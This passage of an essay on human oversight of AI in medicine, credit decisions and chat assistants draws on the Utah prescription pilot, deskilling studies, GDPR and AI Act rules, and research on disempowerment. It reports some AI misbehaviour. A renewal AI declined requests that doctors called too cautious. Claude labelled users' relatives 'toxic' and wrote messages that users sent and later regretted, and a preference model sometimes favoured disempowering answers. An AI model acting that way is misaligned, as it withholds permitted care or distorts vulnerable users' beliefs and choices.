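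On any of these accounts, the programme goes directly from approval to review after the fact, with no stage at which a doctor can veto a renewal. The pharmacist comes closest to having a veto, because every automated renewal arrives labelled as AI-produced and she can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. The AI must also refer any case that is complex, contains conflicting information or falls outside its guidelines, and the patient can ask for a human reviewer at any point.

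In one clause, the state agrees not to discipline a doctor who relies on the AI and whose only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. In the later phases, a prescription could therefore carry the name of a doctor who has never seen it.

### The dispute and the first results

Renewals began in December 2025, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026). In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for the state to suspend the programme. The state refused the next day. Officials argued in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the programme was already as safe as ordinary care because a doctor still approved every renewal. This was a fair defence of the first phase, but the board was worried about what would follow.

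In data from the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors, who worked for Doctronic, agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Doctronic publicly quotes 97% agreement, which appears to include second opinions. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second doctor reviewed renewals that the first did not approve, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate. If only the disputed cases went to a second doctor, the second opinion could raise the figure but never lower it.

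The AI declined to renew in the remaining 28% of cases, and the doctors considered 31% of those decisions, or about nine of every 100 requests, too cautious. One of Doctronic's founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Some patients would get their medicine sooner, but some who needed to see a doctor would presumably be approved too.

By the end of September, patients had made 2,317 requests, and the AI had completed fewer than 600 of them. Two doctors disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals flagged for safety concerns. Nonalgorithmic takes these figures from an investigation published by the broadcaster KUER. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's results for the state.

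If the threshold really is 250 renewals in each of nine classes, the first phase needs at least 2,250, and the programme cannot have completed it by September. In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. So far, though, these results are mostly evidence about an AI that proposes renewals for doctors to approve, and they provide little evidence of how it would perform alone.

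There is also little evidence of benefit. About three months in, the state had no robust data, only anecdotes about the service's convenience and its support for several languages, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

The best objection is that the AI may not have access to patients' medical records. Levothyroxine, a thyroid drug on the list, requires regular blood tests to be used safely. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to patients' health records. In August, researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, still found nothing in public materials to show that the system could access laboratory results or doctors' notes. The system can ask a patient whether she has had her blood test, but if she misremembers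 the result, nothing will trigger a referral. Requiring a doctor's approval would not fix this if the doctor reviewed the same answers without the record.

Utah has approved more pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two large health systems have signed on. Legion's system renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law scholar Michelle Mello considers most of the drugs in Doctronic's pilot low risk but warns that approval for one modest use could quickly lead to a much larger role for AI.

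### Patients who want a human and patients who want the machine

Suppose a man in rural Utah needs more blood pressure tablets, but he works shifts and can't get an appointment for weeks. He has taken the same dose for six years and would happily let the AI renew his prescription. Suspending the programme would protect him from the AI's mistakes, but it would also take away the option he prefers, and running out of tablets is dangerous too.

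The other patient wants to see a doctor. Alan Smith, who chairs the licensing board, told the Associated Press that when he sees people after six months, their medical history or situation has often changed. She may be counting on a conversation to bring up such changes. The agreement lets her ask for human review, but a doctor could meet that requirement by reading the AI's summary and clicking "approve" without talking to her. If clinics cut routine appointments because AI handles the renewals, she could lose the chance to have that conversation even though she can still ask for human review.

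Both patients can have what they want as long as both routes stay open and affordable. The first also needs to know what he is agreeing to. According to the article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Doctronic's terms of service limit damages, require individual arbitration and deny that the service creates a doctor–patient relationship. The state has also excused the company from the usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. A man who wants his tablets by Friday will probably not consider all this before he accepts the terms.

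Doctor and patient can also disagree about the AI's advice. Suppose the software recommends a scan that the doctor thinks is unnecessary. The patient's autonomy gives her a good claim to hear about the disagreement, because she might want a second opinion, but it doesn't oblige the doctor to order a scan against their own judgment.

A harder case arises when the doctor and the software agree. A system might rank cancer treatments by expected survival. The top-ranked drug often damages the nerves in the fingers, and the patient is a pianist who would accept a somewhat higher risk of dying to keep playing. The doctor checks the ranking, finds no error and approves it. Her control is effective and the software has worked as designed, but nobody has asked the patient, who alone can say what the treatment should achieve.

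### Autonomy within a field of expertise

Medical AI could also reduce the doctor's own autonomy. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) examines domain-specific autonomy, the capacity for self-governed action within a particular area of skill or expertise. A radiologist could lose some of this autonomy at work and still run the rest of her life as before.

It has two parts. Skilled competence is the ability to make informed judgments in the field. Authentic value-formation is the ability to develop values and preferences about the work that are one's own. These parts correspond roughly to agency and authenticity, applied to one area of a person's life.

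AI can weaken competence immediately by failing without warning. A radiologist knows the signs of a bad MRI scan, such as the blur when a patient breathes at the wrong moment, and can stop and repeat it. An AI's wrong answer often looks like a right one, and its stated confidence can be high even when it is wrong, so the radiologist has little basis for deciding which outputs to question. Buijsman and colleagues argue that this reduces her autonomy even if she is free to reject any output, because she can't tell when relying on the system serves her goals.

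Competence can fade through lack of use. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses after relying on AI. Someone who learns a skill with AI may also never learn to use it independently. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of students who made specific and relevant comments on each other's work with AI prompts, but whose comments got worse when the prompts were removed.

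A doctor's values can shift too. A doctor who works for years with software that scores every treatment by survival might come to give less weight to patients' comfort without deciding to. Such a shift is harder to show than a loss of skill, because doctors also change their minds for good reasons.

Buijsman and colleagues don't object to every loss. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may not mind if she achieves more with an assistant. They are more worried about losing the ability to make decisions and to control one's own values. They propose four kinds of remedy:

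- Systems should give users better information about when they are likely to fail.
- Designers should divide the roles between person and machine with care.
- Training should protect the skills that people still need.
- Some deliberate friction should make people stop and reflect on their choices.

For the treatment software, useful friction might be a question about what the patient cares about most, shown before any ranking. This would help both the pianist and the doctor. An "Are you sure?" box would probably become one more prompt to click through, as it did for users of coding agents.

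### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. After that, doctors used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date.

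In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors were highly experienced.

| Examinations | Number | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
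| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The effect remained after adjusting for differences such as patients' age and sex. A drop of that size would mean that, in about one patient in 17, doctors missed an adenoma they would have found a few months earlier.

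But the study was observational, and AI was not the only thing that changed. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, an increase of 74%, and busier doctors may look less carefully. AI was supposed to raise detection, yet the last row of the table shows that doctors using it did no better than they had unaided before it arrived. They may have lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it, or something else may have lowered detection in both groups. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% is also small enough to be chance.

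If AI did cause the drop, a change in attention seems more likely to me than forgetting, because three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. A doctor who has got used to waiting for a mark on the screen may search less actively when no mark will appear.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly work without AI to keep their skills, and Buijsman and colleagues want training that protects those skills. The Polish doctors were already doing 47% of their examinations without AI. If the drop in their unaided detection rate was real, regular practice alone did not prevent it. Hospitals might do better to measure each doctor's unaided rate and give feedback when it falls.

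A doctor's unaided skill matters to the patient mainly when the AI is unavailable or wrong. A clinic that always has a working system could accept some loss of that skill if detection with AI were clearly higher than it had ever been without it, but in these centres it was not.

### What a doctor's final say adds

People often defend giving doctors the final say by arguing that a doctor and an AI together will do better than either alone. Two randomised trials give this claim mixed support. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, and half of them could use the language model GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors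 without it.

The doctors with GPT-4 had access to better answers than their own and often did not use them. They had no training in how to prompt the model, while the researchers wrote the prompts carefully when the model was tested alone. The task was also easier than it would be in a clinic, since somebody had already questioned and examined the patient and written down what mattered.

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) reports a second trial, in which 92 doctors worked through cases and decided what to do next, such as whether to start a treatment. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and about the same as GPT-4 alone, so giving doctors the final say had no detectable effect on accuracy. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so an AI working alone would probably do better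 on these cases today.

Whether a final say improves accuracy depends on which answers the doctor overrules. If *a* is the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its errors that she corrects and *w* the share of its right answers that she wrongly replaces, she improves the result only when

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *w*

Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor corrects half of its ten errors. She improves the overall result as long as she changes fewer than five of the 90 right answers to wrong ones. If the AI is right in 98 cases, correcting half of its errors adds only one right answer, and a single mistaken change cancels that gain. As the AI improves, a doctor therefore has to be more selective about overruling it, and Buijsman and colleagues explain why this is difficult when the software gives no sign of which answers are wrong.

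As with the coding agent's faults, some errors matter far more than others. A doctor who catches a heart attack the software missed can do more good than harm even if she wrongly overrules it on a minor diagnosis or two. She may also know things the software doesn't, such as the result of a blood test it can't see or that the patient has been mixing up tablets. Her final say is most valuable in cases like these, and a hospital could ask for her judgment in them without making her confirm every routine result.

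Accuracy matters less once the diagnosis is settled and the choice is between treatments that suit different lives. Even an AI that predicted every survival rate correctly could not tell a pianist how much the use of her hands matters to her. Her doctor can't tell her either, so the final say on that choice should be hers.

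## Automated decisions about people and European rules on oversight

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because her credit score is too low. The clerk who enters her details and reads the result is the user of the scoring system. The woman is the affected person, and she may never see the score. She can't decline the bank's decision the way a patient can decline a treatment that an AI recommends.

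Any human control over the applicant's score therefore belongs to someone who loses little if the score is wrong. European law addresses this partly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which gives the applicant rights against the decision. The AI Act also requires companies that build certain systems to design them so that people like the clerk can catch mistakes.

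### The rule against solely automated decisions

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The text on GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* has three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation.
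- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

The article therefore allows two different roles for a human. Under the general rule, someone has to take part before the bank decides. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a refusal takes effect at once, and a person reviews it only if the applicant asks. This review is an appeal rather than an approval or a veto, and it helps only applicants who know about it and have the energy to use it.

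### When a credit score counts as a decision

The word "solely" creates an obvious loophole. If a clerk has to press a button before the refusal goes out, the bank can say that a human made the decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen*, decided by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) in 2023, a lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated OQ's credit score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

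Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal scholarship site, sets out three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. In the SCHUFA case, it was unclear whether a score counted as a decision. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's computers produced the scores automatically or that a refused loan was a serious enough effect.

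The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the law firm TLT, the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The judges also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank were treated as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method to the applicant under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

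According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, another law firm's commentary, the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so applicants don't have to invoke it. The Court did not rule that SCHUFA's scoring was unlawful, and the German court still had to consider whether national law authorised it.

The judgment makes nominal human involvement a much weaker defence. If a low score practically guarantees a refusal, the credit agency has already made an automated decision by the time a clerk signs the refusal, and the signature does not change how the law classifies that decision.

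How strongly a lender must rely on the score for the rule to apply is still uncertain. Following it in "almost all cases" is clearly enough, but the Court gave no percentage. A high rate of agreement between clerks and the score wouldn't settle the question, just as it didn't for the emergency operator and her alerts. To show that its clerks really decide, a bank would need evidence of what else they consider and what happens when that information conflicts with the score.

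In joint guidelines of 2018, Europe's data protection authorities had already rejected token human involvement. They wanted meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, which is close to effective control. Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement. The Act also permits many more such decisions than Article 22 does, so a stricter definition doesn't necessarily mean that more people get a human decision-maker.

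### The pending change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new wording says a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three exceptions applies. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would replace a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's chamber of labour, also criticised the move away from a general ban.

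"Allowed only if" and "forbidden unless" are logically equivalent, but the wording could still influence judges, who tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. The proposal would also change when an automated decision counts as "necessary" for a contract, which would probably matter more to the loan applicant. On a strict reading of the present law, a bank can hardly call automation necessary when a clerk could assess the application instead. Under the proposal, a human's ability to make the decision would not prevent the bank from automating it.

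Member states restored the prohibition in their drafts but kept this looser idea of necessity. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes the compromise as preserving "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". The May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restores the words "right not to be subject to" and keeps the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. If several automated methods would work equally well, the organisation should choose the least intrusive one.

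None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026, but talks can begin only once the European Parliament adopts its own position. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Parliament had not done so by 25 October and that its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package.

If the looser test remains, banks could rely on the contract exception more often, and more applicants would have a human involved in their case only on appeal. Applicants' formal rights would stay the same, but their protection would depend much more on whether the appeal works.

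### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act places oversight duties on the people who build and use AI systems. Under Article 14, providers must design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both.

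As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. At the bank, the clerk must be able to overrule a score and know enough to judge when she should.

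The word "commensurate" in Article 14 means that more dangerous or more independent systems need more oversight, but the article doesn't specify how much. A bank can't tell from it whether a clerk must approve each refusal, have an hour to veto it, or check a sample at the end of the month. The three arrangements in the 2019 EU guidelines left the same choice open.

The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a security camera against a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. In policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do the most harm, EU or national lawmakers may waive the second check if they consider it disproportionate.

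The word "separately" matters a great deal. Suppose each checker would wrongly accept 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both accept a false match in

0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09

or 9% of cases. If the second checker simply follows the first, the figure stays at 30%. The real result is likely to fall somewhere between, because both people look at the same blurred picture and both know that the computer has found a match.

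### New dates for the high-risk rules

Article 14 does not bind the bank yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a separate package, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The final text is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which according to the law firm Cooley entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

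The Act's rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing and car rental firms. Until December 2027, someone refused a loan by an algorithm has to rely mainly on Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment.

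### Grading by a list of uses

The AI Act classifies systems mainly by what people use them for, whereas driving automation levels depend on what the car and the driver do. The Act prohibits a few practices, imposes the heaviest duties on high-risk uses, requires transparency for some others, such as chatbots, and leaves most of the rest with few specific duties. The same model could be high-risk when it sorts job applications and almost unregulated when it sorts holiday photos.

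Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It lists particular uses within each area, so some of the boundaries are sharp.

| Use | On the high-risk list? |
|---|---|
| Assessing whether someone is creditworthy | Yes |
| Detecting financial fraud | No, the credit entry excludes it |
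| Pricing life or health insurance for individuals | Yes |
| Pricing car insurance | No |
| Filtering job applications | Yes |
| Filtering spam from a recruiter's ordinary mailbox | Probably not |
| Classifying emergency calls | Yes |

A list is practical because a company can usually tell before it launches a product whether the strict rules apply, and its staff don't have to agree on a theory of autonomy first. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the Act also covers providers who place systems on the EU market from outside the Union.

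Uses left off the list can do as much harm as those on it. If fraud software wrongly freezes a man's bank account, he may be unable to pay his rent, which could be worse than being refused a loan. If a spam filter hides an applicant's letter from a recruiter, she loses her chance at the job, just as she would if a hiring system rejected her. Article 22 can cover some of these cases because it applies to serious effects in any field, but it doesn't help when a person was meaningfully involved in the decision and still got it wrong.

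A listed use is also exempt from the high-risk rules if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. A program that turns scanned applications into searchable text might qualify. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, so credit scoring remains subject to the high-risk rules. For other tools, the exemption gives providers some reason to describe their software as preparation for a human decision. But preparation can largely determine what the person decides, as with the mail program that only ranks messages.

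### Whether overseers catch mistakes

These rules assume that people can correct AI systems if they have the authority and information to do so. Ben Green challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). The 41 policies he examined restricted solely automated decisions, stressed that officials keep their discretion, or required meaningful human input.

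Green argues that people mostly can't do what human oversight policies expect of them. They struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice, and they override it in the wrong cases. Green also argues that these policies make matters worse, because a government can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person overseeing it. If something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame that person.

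In 2014, Poland began using software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a person's category but did so in only 0.58% of cases. The reported reasons for this low rate included lack of time and fear of trouble with supervisors, which suggest that the clerks' control was mostly nominal. The rate alone would not show this, because careful clerks would also make few changes if the algorithm were excellent.

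Experiments can separate these explanations because the researchers know when the AI is wrong or biased. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI that either discriminated or was programmed to be fair, and were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Human oversight did not prevent discrimination, though decisions were less biased by gender when the AI was fair. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

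*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. Some people remained open to its influence even when they rated its recommendations as poor or unimportant. Article 14's requirement that overseers remain "aware" of automation bias may therefore not be enough, since being sceptical of a system evidently doesn't always protect people from that bias.

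The effort of overriding an AI system also affects how well people oversee it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. Many offices create the same incentive by asking staff to justify an override in writing but letting them agree with one click.

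The experiments with software agents suggest the same thing, although the people in them were supervising agents that worked for them. A clerk who checks decisions about strangers has even less personal reason to look closely, but professional duty may partly make up for this.

None of these experiments reproduces the conditions in a bank. Participants know that no real applicant will be harmed, they usually have little experience with the system, and, perhaps most importantly, they rarely have information that the AI lacks.

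Evidence from real child welfare work in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. Staff there use a risk score to help decide which calls about possible child neglect or abuse to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a period when a technical fault produced some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated, and that staff reduced this gap to 9%.

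These workers had heard the caller and could look up the family's history, so they had independent grounds for doubting a score. The people screening CVs mostly had the same documents as the AI and no obvious reason to think their own reading was better. Green's first criticism therefore seems right about people who only look over an output, but too strong as a claim about oversight in general.

### Accountability, appeals and better review

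Someone should have to answer for a decision that harms a person, and an algorithm can't. This is an argument for human oversight regardless of how accurate the clerk is. But naming a clerk as overseer achieves this only if she could have changed the decision. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist of technology, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system she barely controlled. It would be fairer to hold the bank responsible, since it chose the scoring system and decided how many files each clerk must review in an hour.

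Appeals are a better argument because they bring in new information. The applicant may know that an unpaid debt belongs to someone with the same name, which is information neither the algorithm nor the clerk had. To contest a score, she needs to know what it was based on. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a customer refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month, the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A mathematical formula alone isn't enough. If the company claims a trade secret, an authority or court has to weigh the competing interests.

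Whether appeals correct more errors than routine review depends on how many people use them. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 100 applicants. Clerks who glance at every refusal catch 15 of the mistakes. If 40 of the 100 people appeal instead and a reviewer corrects 60% of their cases, then

40 × 0.60 = 24

people get the right decision. If only 20 appeal, the number falls to 12, fewer than the clerks caught. These figures are invented, but the general condition is simple: appeals do better when the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, multiplied by the success rate of their appeals, exceeds the catch rate of routine review. An appeal system also leaves out anyone who assumes that the computer must be right or can't spend an afternoon on the phone. A bank could reduce that problem by sending each refusal with its main reasons and a simple way to dispute them.

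Routine review can improve too. Two of Mitchell and colleagues' remedies for people who review AI agents would also suit a bank. Clerks could assess an application before seeing its score, and the bank could plant mistakes in some files, then publish how many the clerks caught. The review form could also require as much explanation for agreeing with the system as for overriding it.

Green's proposal for "institutional oversight" goes further. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after approval. This would be slow and expensive for minor tools, but it seems reasonable for a system that decides who receives benefits. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system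 effectively, and the most direct way to check this would be to test real overseers on real mistakes.

### Control for the user and control for someone else

A woman who lets an assistant book her flight holds control for her own sake. She can give it up because she is busy, since she is the one who waits at the airport if the assistant picks a bad connection. A clerk who checks applicants' scores holds control to protect the applicants, so being tired of checking doesn't entitle her to stop.

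The difference also changes how to judge whether there is enough control. The traveller needs to be able to set the terms of the booking and stand by the result. What matters for the applicant is that wrong refusals get corrected, and the clerk's discretion helps her only if it leads to such corrections. More discretion can even harm her. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, participants' own biases still affected their choices when the AI was fair, so a woman facing a prejudiced clerk might be safer if he could not overrule the score.

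Some applicants would therefore prefer a fair algorithm with a human available on appeal, while others would want to explain an unusual income to a person before anyone calculates a score. When the protection exists for applicants' sake, they have a better claim to waive it than the clerk does, and the consent exception in Article 22 gives them a way to do so. That choice is real only if the bank also offers a human assessment at a similar price and speed, rather than making consent a condition of getting any loan.

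## Chat assistants and influence on what people believe and want

Suppose a woman's sister hasn't answered her messages for two weeks. The woman describes the situation to a chat assistant, which replies that the silence is deliberate and that the sister sounds "toxic". The woman asks the assistant to write a message ending the relationship, then sends it to her sister.

She typed every request, pressed "send" herself and could have closed the window at any point, so most scales of human control would put her firmly in charge. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the assistant only reaches level 4, because it suggests something and she does the rest. Feng and colleagues would probably call her an operator. But the assistant had influenced what she believed about her sister and what she wanted to do before she had a decision to make. Scales of who decides and who acts don't measure that influence,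 because they start at the decision. Requiring her approval would not help either, since she approved everything.

A woman who wants to break with her sister after talking to a chat assistant still has her agency, but it is unclear whether the wish is authentic, meaning really her own. The assistant's influence alone doesn't show that it isn't, because a close friend might have told her the same thing and any useful answer changes what somebody believes. It matters more whether the assistant's account was accurate, given that it had heard only her side, and whether she would stand by her judgment after thinking it over.

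### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this kind of influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

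In the paper's example, a man is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince him that the forest is only scrubland, pressure him into putting economic needs first when he cares more about nature, or draft a public comment that misstates his position. In all three cases, he still makes the decision and submits the comment.

Dependence is not always disempowering under this definition. Someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill, but she can still see the world accurately and act on her values. Deferring to another person can be harmless too. The definition is somewhat broader than the word's ordinary meaning, since even misreading a bus timetable counts as slight disempowerment. It is more useful as a list of what to look for in a transcript than as a definition.

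An automated tool rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The researchers mostly measured potential because a single transcript rarely shows what the user did next or what she values. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in about one in 1,300 conversations and for distorted actions in one in 6,000. Anthropic's own summary, *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), gives a rate of about one in 2,100 for value judgments. Mild forms were much more common, appearing in one in 50 to one in 70 conversations for each category.

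These are rates per conversation, and people have many conversations. If someone had 300 in a year, each with an independent one-in-1,300 chance of severe potential for distorted beliefs, the chance of at least one would be

1 − (1 − 1/1,300)^300 ≈ 0.21

or about 21%. The real share of users should be lower because the risk is concentrated. Sharma and colleagues found much higher rates in personal areas such as relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and the potential for disempowerment generally rose with vulnerability. An average that includes people fixing spreadsheets therefore understates the risk to someone asking about her sister at midnight.

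Some of the patterns closely resemble her case. Assistants labelled people they knew only from the user's description as "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do about the relationship. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, with emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours". Users appeared to send them with few or no changes. Some later regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me". These comments are the kind of evidence Prunkl asks for, and they are better evidence of inauthenticity than anything an outsider could infer from the messages, because they come from the people whose values are in question.

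In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. According to Anthropic, approval fell below the baseline when there were signs that users had actually acted against their values or adopted a judgment that wasn't theirs. But users who seemed to have taken on false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations highly, presumably without knowing that the beliefs were false.

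The ratings come only from people who chose to leave feedback, and conversations about personal matters may attract more thumbs-up for other reasons. Still, the ratings are a problem for any company that trains its models on user approval. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training. Anthropic had built it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer. The share of feedback conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential seemed to grow between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The researchers don't know why. The models, the people leaving feedback, or how far those people trusted AI may have changed.

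### How a product can give control and still reduce autonomy

A transcript also leaves out what happens to the user between conversations. In *Supporting human autonomy in AI systems*, Calvo, Peters and colleagues offer a way to take the rest of the user's life into account. They define autonomy as acting in ways one endorses, which is different from being independent or in control. By this definition, a person can be autonomous while willingly depending on a technology, and a product can undermine her autonomy by forcing her to keep control she would rather give up.

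Their model, METUX, divides people's experience of technology into six spheres. They apply it to YouTube's video recommender, and the table uses the example of an imaginary viewer who wants to learn the guitar.

| Sphere | What it covers | The viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Starting to use the product | He signs up for the free lessons, without learning how the company will use his data |
| Interface | Using its controls | He can search, pause and turn off autoplay |
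| Task | Doing something specific with it | He finds a lesson on a difficult chord in seconds |
| Behaviour | The wider activity that the task serves | He watches lessons instead of practising |
| Life | Effects on everything else he does | He stays up until two and is tired at work |
| Society | Effects beyond the individual user | Videos that hold attention spread, whether or not they are accurate |

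A man who stays up late watching videos has plenty of control over the interface, so another button wouldn't help him much. But he loses autonomy in his life if he doesn't endorse the late nights. If he would say "I use it more than I'd like to", Calvo and colleagues would not count his use as fully autonomous, even though he clicked on every video himself.

They blame part of this on the business model. A platform that sells its users' attention to advertisers has a reason to keep people watching, so its recommendations don't impartially serve the viewer's wishes. A chat assistant trained on thumbs-up ratings can go wrong in a similar way, even without advertising.

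A designer can use the six spheres to see where to look for harm, but not to weigh gains in one sphere against losses in another. If the viewer loses sleep but also becomes a decent guitarist, Calvo and colleagues' definition implies that he should decide whether it was worth it. Many people who use chatbots every day say that chatbots have made them more able to act, and this often matters more to them than the chatbots' mistakes. Their view deserves weight, although a user with a false belief would probably feel more capable too.

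### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

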